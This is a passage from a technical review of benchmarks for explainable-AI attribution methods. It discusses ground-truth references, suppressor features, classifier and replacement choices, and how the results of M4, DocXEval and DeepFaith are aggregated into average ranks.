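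In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) derived four reference answers from each object's mask: the whole region, its boundary, a box around it and a central point. They compared each reference with explanations from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, saliency (the size of the plain gradient) and Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM's heatmap with pixel-level gradients. They averaged standardised scores from four metrics, each in two versions. The soft version uses the size of every attribution, while the hard version generally keeps only the top 10% of pixels and treats them alike.

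For each method, they ranked the four references by how well the method matched them. They then compared the soft and hard rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of reference pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The last two columns below come from their published scores. For each reference, these scores average zero over the four methods, so they also show which method did best.

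| Dataset | Mean τ | Methods whose best reference changed | Best method on the region, soft | Best method on the region, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.67 | 1 of 4 | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Brain MRI | 0.42 | 1 of 4 | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Solid shapes | 0.42 | 2 of 4 | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Chest CT | −0.17 | 3 of 4 | Saliency | Saliency |

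For Guided Grad-CAM on the chest scans, the order of the references reversed completely. The τ values are for rankings of references, so they don't measure how stable a ranking of methods is. But the choice of reference can also change which method ranks first. With flat shapes and soft metrics, Integrated Gradients ranks first when the reference is the region, and Guided Grad-CAM ranks first when it is the boundary.

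Because the scores are standardised, a method's "best" reference is also the one on which it does best relative to the other three methods, so comparing it with different methods could change which reference is best. Experimenters therefore know the right answer only in the sense that they know where they put the object, and they still have to choose a criterion for whether an explanation locates it.

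### Whether the classifier uses the planted features

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that generated the label from the features that influence the classifier's prediction. XAI-TRIS scores explanations against the features that generated the label. Agarwal and colleagues object to this kind of benchmark because a trained model may not rely on those features. If it doesn't, the benchmark will penalize an explanation that accurately describes the model.

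In an image test from XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues placed objects on textured backgrounds and trained a convolutional network to classify the objects. When every object appeared equally often on every background, three explanation methods put 94% to 96% of their attribution on the object. When certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the share fell to between 50% and 53%. Lee and colleagues say it fell because the network had learned to use the background.

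A classifier may also need only some of the planted features. In the linear XAI-TRIS problem, a network could use only the pixels where the T can appear and ignore those where the L can appear. A perfect explanation of that network would get the maximum score for mass accuracy but only about 0.5 for precision. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added mass accuracy because of it.

Even a perfect classifier can rely on a feature unrelated to the label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with a signal s, an unrelated disturbance d, and two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. If s = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. With (0, 0) as the reference input, Integrated Gradients attributes 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, which describes the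 subtraction correctly. But x₂ carries no information about s, so under the XAI-TRIS rule only x₁ is important. Mass accuracy ignores signs, so this correct explanation scores 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. Blurred backgrounds contain many suppressors, because a network can use the pixels next to a shape to estimate and subtract the noise underneath it. Most explanation methods scored lower on blurred noise than on independent noise. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) removed the correlations between pixels before training. Three of their five techniques brought average scores almost back to the level for independent noise, although the gain varied between explanation methods. This suggests that suppressors caused much of the drop.

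Proponents reply that people want to know about the label as well as the classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who sees age highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease, or distrust a sound model.

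This is a good reason to want methods that leave suppressors out. But it means XAI-TRIS doesn't measure faithfulness, so a method can score low even if it describes the classifier accurately. Haufe and colleagues also point out that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a deletion-style test gives a method a higher score for highlighting it. The two kinds of benchmark can therefore rank the same methods differently without either being wrong.

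Benchmark designers can also try to make the classifier match the ground truth. Agarwal and colleagues generate data with independent features and prove that any accurate model trained on them will follow the ground truth. Lee and colleagues object that this guarantee assumes the most accurate possible model, whereas actual training produces imperfect ones. They build their networks by hand to ensure that they follow the ground truth, but nobody would deploy such networks. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) train an image classifier instead of building it by hand, but they choose the trigger pattern it learns to respond to.

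### Whether the results carry over to natural data

The properties that make a built dataset easy to score can also make it unlike natural data. Independent features rule out suppressors, but real columns usually depend on one another. Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP and partial dependence ranked in one order on synthetic data with independent features and in the reverse order on real tables.

A ranking may not even hold from one built dataset to another. Gjølbye and colleagues reran three XAI-TRIS problems with a new method, PatternLocal, designed to discount suppressors. With moving shapes on blurred noise, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods, but the edge detectors matched or beat it. The edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack the sharp outlines that had helped them on XAI-TRIS. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every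 method against the ground truth on separate images, which nobody can do with natural data.

A method can also appear to succeed because the planted feature is easy to see. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and the third had no watermarks. The classifier trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC, an accuracy measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was uninformative.

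All five explanation methods highlighted the watermark for all three classifiers, so highlighting it for this one doesn't show that they worked. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in how much attribution the watermark's area received, while its presence in the test image explained more than 45%.

The extra highlighting may have been right. The classifier trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.85 on the set in which most dog photographs had a watermark, so the watermark probably did affect its predictions. Still, an experimenter who had tested only the first classifier would have concluded that the methods had detected what it had learned. A test with a planted feature needs a control classifier, trained on data in which that feature doesn't help predict the label.

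Haufe and colleagues accept that ground-truth benchmarks offer "only partial validation", because no constructed dataset can cover everything that occurs in real data. They value such benchmarks mainly for finding counterexamples. Lee and colleagues concede that results on hand-built networks may not hold in the real world, but argue that interactions and conflicts between features occur there too.

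The DeepLift error supports using constructed data to find software faults. A poor score is harder to interpret when the software works properly. Integrated Gradients did much worse than Shapley value sampling on the hand-built conflict network, but had the lowest average error of the seven methods on the trained networks.

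## The choice of classifier, and what changes between tables, text and images

In XAI-Units, replacing a hand-built network with a trained one changed how the explanation methods ranked on the same task. A metric can only score a method's explanations of a particular classifier, so every benchmark scores the method and the classifier together.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues treat these weights as the correct explanation of the model, and compute the share of feature pairs that an explanation puts in the same order as the weights. On the HELOC credit data, plain gradients scored 1.000, LIME 0.923, SHAP 0.603 and random attributions 0.500.

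Gradients get a perfect score because the gradient of a logistic regression is its list of weights multiplied by a single number, so it always ranks the features in the same order as the weights. SHAP measures how much each feature moves an applicant's weighted sum away from the average. Suppose the weighted sum is 2x₁ + x₂, the average applicant has 0 for both features, and one applicant has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3. The gradient ranks x₁ first because its weight is larger. SHAP ranks x₂ first because it adds 3 to this applicant's sum, while x₁ adds only 0.2. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but SHAP scores lower because its ranking differs from that of the weights. A neural network has no such list of weights, so the test can't be used there and gradients are no longer guaranteed to score best.

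### Which classifiers a method can explain

Gradient methods need a classifier whose output changes smoothly with its input. A decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a split, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a tree splits on income only at 30,000, for example, raising an income from 20,000 to 20,001 changes nothing. Random forests and boosted trees such as XGBoost have the same problem because they average or add the outputs of many trees. A tabular benchmark therefore has to leave out either the gradient methods or the trees, or use different methods for trees and smooth classifiers.

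Agarwal and colleagues left out tree-based models. They used logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each, and four of their six explanation methods need gradients. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested logistic regression and two tree-based models, random forests and XGBoost, on 32 datasets. They describe these classifiers as widely used. Their explanation methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction. All three need only the classifier's outputs.

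A bank that uses XGBoost can't act on OpenXAI's good results for gradients, and the results from OpenXAI and from Pereira and colleagues' benchmark conflict on whether LIME or SHAP is better. One of OpenXAI's faithfulness metrics adds a little noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and records how far the prediction moves. On HELOC with logistic regression, the average movement was 0.076 for LIME and 0.045 for SHAP, so LIME did better. Pereira and colleagues correlated the attributions with the changes in prediction when features were replaced. On rows that all three classifiers got right, Kernel SHAP beat LIME at every level of classifier performance.

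This reversal may be due to the classifiers, the datasets, the metrics or the settings. Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME did badly because they set its neighbourhood so narrowly. Both benchmarks include logistic regression, so their results could have been compared on that classifier, but Pereira and colleagues publish their scores pooled over the three classifiers.

Selbæk and Hammer compared only methods that don't need gradients, so they could test boosted trees and a neural network on the same tables. A benchmark that also includes gradient methods could report their results separately, for the neural network only.

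### Does stability belong to the classifier?

Researchers also use explanations to compare classifiers, for example by claiming that one architecture's explanations are more stable than another's. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that such a claim is invalid unless it names the explanation method or holds across several methods. They compare leaving out the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

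Their evidence comes from three convolutional networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the last layer of each network, then fine-tuned the whole network. For each X-ray, they compared the regions that an explanation highlighted before and after fine-tuning. The score is the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once, so a score of 1 means the region didn't change. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, to keep corrected mistakes out of the comparison.

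They used two explanation methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Both are relatives of Grad-CAM, but they use the gradients differently.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable when measured with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the network and the method together. They recommend that papers report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and that developers prefer networks such as DenseNet201, whose score hardly depends on the method.

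One objection is that the two methods should be expected to disagree because they measure different things. Elangovan and Ting accept this, and they seem right that it supports their position, because a result from one method then can't establish stability in general.

A bigger problem is that their data don't support the complete reversal they describe. ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, and only the top two networks swap places. Those two swap in only one of the five classes, pneumonia. The averages also give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, counts for 53% of the score. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019.

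A lead that small could easily depend on the training run. Elangovan and Ting report significant differences (p < 0.001), but their tests use images as the repeated observations and include only one trained network per architecture, so the tests can't show whether a second DenseNet201, trained with another seed, would get a similar score.

InceptionV3 also started with a lower F1 score than DenseNet201. (F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Fine-tuning raised InceptionV3's score from 0.767 to 0.965, and DenseNet201's only from 0.935 to 0.941. Because InceptionV3 improved much more, its explanations would be expected to change more.

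The narrower claim holds despite these objections. InceptionV3's score fell from 0.777 to 0.643 when the explanation method changed but the trained network and images stayed the same. The advice to prefer DenseNet201 needs testing with repeated training runs and more explanation methods before anyone should follow it.

### Why papers should report accuracy

A classifier's accuracy affects how useful a ranking of explanation methods is. Li, Du and colleagues warn in *M4*, a benchmark published at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, that a badly trained model's predictions and attributions can both be random.

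A weak classifier can also leave the explanation methods with nearly equal scores. Suppose a loan classifier has learned so little that it gives every possible applicant a probability between 0.68 and 0.72. Every point on every deletion curve then lies in that range, as does the area under each curve. The benchmark still ranks the methods from first to last, but their scores differ by at most 0.04.

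Pereira and colleagues grouped their results by F1 score to see whether explanations improve with the classifier. They found only a weak relationship, and in some cases better classifiers had worse explanations. On rows that all the classifiers got right, Kernel SHAP's average faithfulness (where 1 is the best possible score) was 0.57 for classifiers with an F1 between 0.50 and 0.55, but 0.28 for those above 0.95.

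The groups contain different datasets, so this doesn't show that accurate classifiers are harder to explain. Complexity scores also rise with F1 and have a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features, so the accurate classifiers probably had wider tables. Kernel SHAP works poorly on wide tables. The widest has 1,776 columns, and Kernel SHAP fitted each explanation to 200 altered copies of a row, which is too few to determine a separate weight for every column. To isolate the effect of accuracy, experimenters would have to explain a good and a bad classifier trained on the same dataset.

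Results also depend on which rows are explained. Pereira and colleagues explained up to five rows per class that all three classifiers got right, and up to five that all three got wrong. LIME was less faithful on the wrong predictions in eight of the ten F1 groups. A benchmark that explains only correct predictions, as XAI-TRIS does, may therefore make LIME look better than it would on a random sample. Readers need to know the classifier's accuracy and which predictions the experimenters explained.

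### What counts as a feature, and what removing one means

The classifier usually changes with the data type, and so do the features.

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of features | 4 to 1,776 columns in the 32 datasets of Pereira and colleagues | up to a few hundred words | 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels |
| A common replacement for a removed feature | the column's mean | a mask token, which stands for a hidden word | a grey or black patch, or the average image |
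| Methods tied to one kind of classifier | TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees | attention-based methods, for transformers | Grad-CAM, for convolutional networks |

Each type of replacement has its own problem. In a table, the mean of a yes/no column such as home ownership might be 0.7, a value no applicant can have. Language models such as BERT are trained to predict masked words, but other text classifiers may never have been trained with a mask token. In a photograph, covering a patch with grey often removes very little information, because the surrounding patches show much the same thing. Removing one of 196 patches may not change a prediction at all, whereas removing one of eight columns can change it a lot.

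Metric values mean different things for different data types. The entropy metric for complexity has a maximum of ln k for k features. An explanation that spreads its weight evenly over all eight columns of a table scores ln 8, or 2.08. One that weights ten of an image's 196 patches equally and ignores the rest scores ln 10, or 2.30. Lower is better, so the table explanation gets the better score, even though it singles out no columns and the image explanation narrows the evidence to about a twentieth of the picture. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 1.00 for the table and 0.44 for the image, which correctly ranks the image explanation as less complex. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction, but Pereira and colleagues don't, which helps explain why their complexity scores rise with the number of columns.

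The replacement value can also favour one method. Feature Ablation scores each feature by how much the prediction changes when that feature is replaced, and the faithfulness metric in Pereira and colleagues' study correlates attributions with changes of nearly the same kind. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this overlap is why Feature Ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on correctly classified rows, far ahead of the other two methods. On a second metric, which removes features one after another like a deletion test, the three methods were almost level. For classifiers with an F1 between 0.70 and 0.75, they scored 0.488, 0.495 and 0.500.

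### Rank 7 of 9 and rank 7 of 15

Ranks can replace scores that aren't comparable across data types, but the same rank can reflect a different level of performance when the number of methods differs. The number often differs because some methods work on only one data type. An average rank of 7 is poor among nine methods, where seventh place beats only two, but middling among 15, where it beats eight.

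A simple repair is to divide the number of rivals that did better by the total number of rivals:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (pool size − 1)

The best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Seventh of nine becomes 0.75, and seventh of 15 becomes 0.43.

Suppose nine methods run on both tables and images, and six more run only on images. Method A ranks seventh of nine on tables and seventh of 15 on images. Method B ranks fifth on tables and tenth on images.

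| Calculation | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 7.0 | 7.5 | A |
| Average normalised rank | 0.59 | 0.57 | B |
| Average rank among the nine shared methods, if the image-only methods took places 1 to 6 | 4.0 | 4.5 | A |
| Average rank among the nine shared methods, if the image-only methods took places 8 and 9 and four of the last five | 7.0 | 6.5 | B |

Normalising puts the ranks on the same scale, and here it changes the winner. But normalised ranks don't show which methods were compared. The first two rows of the table stay the same wherever the six image-only methods finish, while the comparison among the nine shared methods depends on where they finish. Adding six image methods that ranked below all the others would improve the others' normalised ranks on images, even though their performance hadn't changed. Normalising also makes one place worth an eighth on tables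 and a fourteenth on images, so swapping two adjacent methods on tables affects their average ranks almost twice as much as the same swap on images.

It's safer to rank only the methods that ran in every setting, and then average those ranks. Methods that work on a single data type can have their own table.

### M4: the same metrics for images and text

M4 was an early attempt to test explanation methods on images and text with the same faithfulness metrics. For images, Li and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, and nine pretrained networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For text, they used MovieReview, which contains film reviews labelled by sentiment, and fine-tuned language models from the BERT family. They list five of these models but mention six elsewhere. The pools of explanation methods aren't identical, because the benchmark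 adds methods designed for transformers to general ones such as LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an input.

They started with a check that every benchmark could copy. They scored random attributions alongside real ones on one network, ResNet-50:

| Attributions | Average fall in prediction, most important first (higher is better) | Gap between the two removal orders (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
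|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |

On the first metric, Grad-CAM looks barely better than chance. Deleting random pixels damages a photograph so much that the prediction falls regardless of the explanation. Random attributions score 0.599, so a score of 0.6 is almost meaningless without that baseline. The second metric removes the pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first, and measures the gap between the curves. Most of the general damage cancels out, and Grad-CAM moves from last of the three methods to first. Infidelity, which compares the attributions with the effect of random changes to the input, ranks SmoothGrad first.

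Another of the five metrics conflicts with the idea that an explanation should describe a particular classifier. Li and colleagues explain several networks with the same method, average the explanations and use the average as a proxy for the correct explanation. Each network's explanation scores higher the more it resembles the average. If eight networks detect a cow by its body and the ninth by the grass, a faithful explanation of the ninth gets a low score. Li and colleagues accept that the metric works only with many well-trained models, but even well-trained models may use different evidence.

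M4 also has only one dataset for each data type. If a method does well on ImageNet and badly on MovieReview, the cause could be the difference between images and text or something particular to these two datasets. Distinguishing between these causes would require several datasets of each type.

### Crossing datasets with classifiers: DocXEval

*TextFocus* (2024) compares six attribution methods on three sentence-classification tasks and finds Integrated Gradients best overall when faithfulness and computing requirements are considered together. Experimenters need to test every classifier on every dataset to separate the influence of the dataset from that of the classifier.

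Saifullah and colleagues do this for scanned documents such as letters, forms and receipts, where a classifier may use the words, their order, their position on the page and the page image. They train four transformers on each of eight datasets, which gives 32 settings, and test 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics. BERT and RoBERTa use only the words and their order, LiLT adds the layout, and LayoutLMv3 adds both the layout and the image.

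Three of the datasets are for classifying documents by type, four are for giving each word a label (such as "total" on a receipt), and one is for answering questions about a page. Saifullah and colleagues report all the accuracies, which vary widely. On FUNSD, a set of 199 forms, BERT has an F1 of 65% and LayoutLMv3 has 88%, while all four models classify at least 97% of the documents in DocLayNet correctly. If explanation methods rank differently for BERT and LayoutLMv3 on FUNSD, the cause may be accuracy rather than architecture.

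They choose the replacement values by experiment:

1. List several candidates for each kind of input, such as a mask token or a padding token for words, and an average image or random pixels for the page image.
2. For every combination of candidates, replace a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features and measure how well the classifier still performs, using three seeds.
3. For each candidate, average the loss of performance over all the combinations that include it.
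4. Keep the candidate with the smallest loss.

They reason that every candidate removes information, so an unusually large loss probably comes from inputs unlike anything the classifier saw in training. For LayoutLMv3, the procedure favoured the mask token for words, zeros for word order and the average image for the page. The procedure is more principled than picking a value by habit, but it assumes that all the candidates remove about the same amount of information. A candidate that left some of the information in place would also cause a small loss, and the procedure would wrongly select it.

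To rank the methods, Saifullah and colleagues average each metric over the documents in a setting, rank all 13 methods within the setting and then average the ranks. All 13 methods run on all four transformers, so the pools are equal. These methods did best in each family of metrics:

| Family | Metrics | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 | Occlusion, Raw Attention, Feature Ablation, Integrated Gradients |
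| Complexity | 4 | LIME, Raw Attention, Occlusion, Feature Ablation |
| Robustness | 2 | Attention Rollout, Raw Attention, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion |
| Formal properties, such as whether attributions add up to the change in the prediction | 2 | LIME, Integrated Gradients, Raw Attention, Occlusion |

Raw Attention uses the weights with which a transformer combines its inputs, and Attention Rollout combines those weights across layers. Saifullah and colleagues consider occlusion the most reliable method overall. Some of its lead in faithfulness may arise because the metrics replace features with the same values that occlusion uses. This can't be the full explanation, since Raw Attention replaces nothing and comes second.

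Many of the differences in rank weren't statistically significant, and two faithfulness metrics hardly separated the methods. One of them, monotonicity, is 1 if the prediction rises at every step as features are added back, and 0 otherwise. It was nearly always 0, although it had given a usable ranking on BEExAI's tables, so a metric that works on one data type may fail on another.

The leading methods also disagree about what a classifier relies on, and how much they disagree depends on the dataset. The table below gives the share of LayoutLMv3's top 10% of features that came from each kind of input in two document-classification datasets.

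| Dataset | Method | Words | Word order | Layout | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco3482 | Integrated Gradients | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Tobacco3482 | Occlusion | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| RVL-CDIP | Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| RVL-CDIP | Occlusion | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

On Tobacco3482, Integrated Gradients and occlusion both rank the image as the most important input. On RVL-CDIP, occlusion still ranks the image first, but Integrated Gradients ranks the words first. We can't tell from accuracy which input matters more. LayoutLMv3 classifies 94% of these documents correctly, but BERT reaches 90% from the words alone, so a good classifier could rely heavily on either the words or the image.

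Saifullah and colleagues describe the rankings for the three tasks as broadly consistent with the overall ranking, with minor variations. They chart the ranks but report no correlation between them. Some agreement is inevitable because the overall ranking is an average of the task rankings. Of the 32 settings, 16 come from word labelling, 12 from document classification and only four from question answering. A method that ranked second in every word-labelling setting, sixth in every classification setting and twelfth of 13 in every question-answering setting would still have an overall average rank of 4.75.

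The evidence is weakest for question answering, because its four settings share one dataset and Saifullah and colleagues had too few observations to test the differences between pairs of methods. Someone choosing a method for that task should start with the question-answering ranking but treat it as provisional. All four classifiers are transformers, so agreement between the tasks doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for another kind of network.

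## What an average rank measures

An overall ranking, such as the one for scanned documents, gives each method a single number, its average rank. A practitioner who sees one method at 3.4 and another at 4.2 will probably choose the first. Whether that's a good choice depends on which results were averaged.

### The formula

Suppose an experimenter ranks k methods N times, for example once per dataset, once per metric or once per input. If a method takes places r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_N, its average rank is

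R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends comparing classifiers by their average ranks, with tied classifiers each given the mean of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. Under this rule, the average ranks of k methods always have a mean of (k + 1)/2, so a method with an average rank near 8 among fifteen methods, or near 5 among nine, is middling.

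Average ranks have two advantages over average scores. They have no units, so an experimenter can combine ranks based on a correlation with ranks based on an area under a curve. They also limit the effect of extreme scores. Suppose a method beats its only rival by 0.02 in nine settings and loses by 0.50 in the tenth. Its average score is 0.032 lower than the rival's, but its average rank is better, at 1.1 against 1.9. Demšar generally prefers methods that do well on as many problems as possible, though he accepts that a large failure should sometimes count heavily. For example, a hospital might well want the tenth setting to count heavily if that setting used the hospital's own scans.

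### What ranks leave out

Ranks don't show how good the scores are. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scores LIME and SHAP by a rank correlation that is about 0 for random attributions. On California Housing, LIME gets 0.711 and SHAP gets 0.626. On Wine Quality, LIME gets 0.313 and SHAP gets 0.290. LIME scores higher on both datasets, so its average rank is 1 and SHAP's is 2, but LIME's score on Wine Quality is half of SHAP's score on California Housing.

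Ranks can also turn tiny differences into wide gaps. In Saifullah and colleagues' document benchmark, nearly all the methods had almost identical infidelity scores but were still ranked in order. On sparseness, the average ranks were far apart, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant. In Demšar's example, four versions of a decision-tree learner had average ranks from 1.96 to 3.14 across 14 datasets. The largest gap, 1.18, was below the 1.25 needed for significance at the 5% level when comparing every pair.

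### Whether a method beats a random explanation

A method can rank well even if it is no better than a random explanation, as long as its rivals are no better either. Stassin and colleagues tested whether faithfulness metrics would identify such methods. They compared nine real methods with three dummy ones: random numbers, the Sobel edge detector, and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image. They ranked all twelve on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and on 2,000 small images from CIFAR-10, using another ResNet-50.

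The three dummy explanations ignore the classifier, so they should rank near the bottom on faithfulness. No faithfulness metric ranked all three there in every setting. With ResNet-50, random numbers ranked well on pixel flipping (another name for the deletion test) and on selectivity, which is the same test applied to patches. On one monotonicity metric, the bright spot ranked best or worst depending on the dataset.

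Two of the dummies, the edge detector and the bright spot, might legitimately do well. Objects have edges and photographers tend to put them in the middle, so these dummies may highlight pixels that the classifier does use. This doesn't apply to random numbers, which may rank well because, as in M4, deleting scattered pixels lowers the prediction anyway.

Readers can only spot this problem if the table includes a random explanation or a score measured against one. Saifullah and colleagues report such a score for one of their metrics, the average fall in the prediction as they remove features. They subtract the fall from removing features in random order, so a score of zero means the explanation is no better than chance.

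### Averaging first or ranking first

The order of the calculation can decide the winner. Two invented methods, A and B, have these scores in three settings, and higher is better:

| | A's score | B's score | A's rank | B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Setting 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| Setting 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |

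A has the better mean score, but B has the better median score and average rank. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, a paper on competitions between algorithms, calls the two procedures aggregate-then-rank and rank-then-aggregate (or rank-then-average, when the last step is a mean). The mean score depends on how large a method's wins and losses are, while the average rank, when only two methods are compared, depends only on how often each one wins.

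Real rankings are sensitive to this choice too. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* compares the procedures on all the image segmentation competitions of 2015, in which algorithms outlined structures in medical images. In some competitions, almost every team changed place when the procedure changed. Resampling experiments showed that rankings on a single metric were more stable when the organisers took each algorithm's mean score first and then ranked the algorithms.

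That favours averaging first, but only for scores that share a unit. Benchmarks with many metrics therefore often mix the two procedures. Saifullah and colleagues average scores within each setting and ranks across settings. Stassin and colleagues rank the methods on each image and average those ranks. Both publish "average ranks", but the two calculations could put different methods first given the same scores.

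The choice of what to average over matters as much as the order. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) ranked LIME, SHAP, Anchor (which explains a prediction by a rule) and a combination of the three. They used ten rows from each of several tables and ranked the methods separately on each of three metrics. These are the average ranks on German Credit in one version of their experiment, with the number of rivals each method beat by a statistically significant margin in brackets.

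| Method | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 1.6 (2) | 2.4 (1) | 2.1 (0) | 2.03 |
| SHAP | 3.4 (0) | 1.0 (3) | 2.0 (0) | 2.13 |
| Anchor | 1.7 (2) | 3.9 (0) | 2.5 (0) | 2.70 |
| LIME | 3.3 (0) | 2.5 (1) | 3.4 (0) | 3.07 |

SHAP and the combination look almost equal in the last column, which isn't in the paper. That single average doesn't show that SHAP was the most stable method on all ten rows and had the worst average rank for complexity. The brackets show that no method significantly beat any other on faithfulness, even though the average ranks range from 2.0 to 3.4.

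### DeepFaith: ten metrics in twelve settings

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, used average ranks to argue for a new method. DeepFaith is a neural network that learns to explain another model's predictions. Guo and colleagues train it separately for each setting:

1. They run existing explanation methods on many inputs.
2. When several explanations of the same input are nearly identical, they keep one.
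3. They score the remaining explanations with ten faithfulness metrics and discard any that falls below a cutoff on any metric. The cutoff removes roughly the worst 13% to 22% on each one.
4. They train the network to imitate the explanations that are left.
5. They gradually switch to a second training goal, which is that the summed attributions of a group of features should correlate with the change in the prediction when that group is removed.

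They also prove that an explanation with the best possible correlation for every collection of feature groups would be best on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and the trained network can only approximate it.

The twelve settings cover images, text and tables. The image datasets are ImageNet and OCT (cross-sectional scans of the retina), each with three networks: DeiT (a vision transformer), EfficientNet and ResNet. The text datasets are IMDb and AG News, each with a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence. For tables, one small neural network predicts people's age group from a health survey, and another predicts the sales channel of a wholesaler's customers. In every setting, Guo and colleagues averaged each metric over the test inputs, ranked the methods on each metric, and averaged each method's ten ranks.

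| Setting | Methods | DeepFaith | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCT, DeiT | 15 | 3.4 | Kernel SHAP, 4.2 |
| OCT, EfficientNet | 15 | 2.9 | LRP, 4.5 |
| OCT, ResNet | 15 | 4.1 | Integrated Gradients, 4.8 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 15 | 4.4 | Grad-CAM++, 4.9 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 15 | 4.4 | LRP, 5.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 15 | 3.3 | LRP, 4.5 |
| IMDb, LSTM | 9 | 2.3 | Integrated Gradients, 3.3 |
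| IMDb, transformer | 9 | 2.1 | Occlusion, 3.6 |
| AG News, LSTM | 9 | 2.9 | Gradient SHAP and occlusion, 2.9 |
| AG News, transformer | 9 | 2.7 | Occlusion, 2.7 |
| Health survey | 9 | 1.8 | Integrated Gradients and saliency, 2.8 |
| Wholesale customers | 9 | 1.8 | DeepLift, 2.3 |

DeepFaith has the best average rank in ten settings and ties for the best in the two that use AG News. Since each average covers ten metrics, a difference of 0.1 equals one place on one metric, so DeepFaith's lead of 0.5 on ImageNet with DeiT equals five places summed across the metrics.

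DeepFaith also has an advantage over its rivals because Guo and colleagues filter its training examples with the same ten metrics that later rank it, and its second training objective is nearly the same as the formula for one of them. The scores come from inputs held out of training, and this approach is legitimate if a user wants what these metrics measure. But DeepFaith's average rank then partly measures how well training optimized it for these metrics.

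### Inside one average: OCT with DeiT

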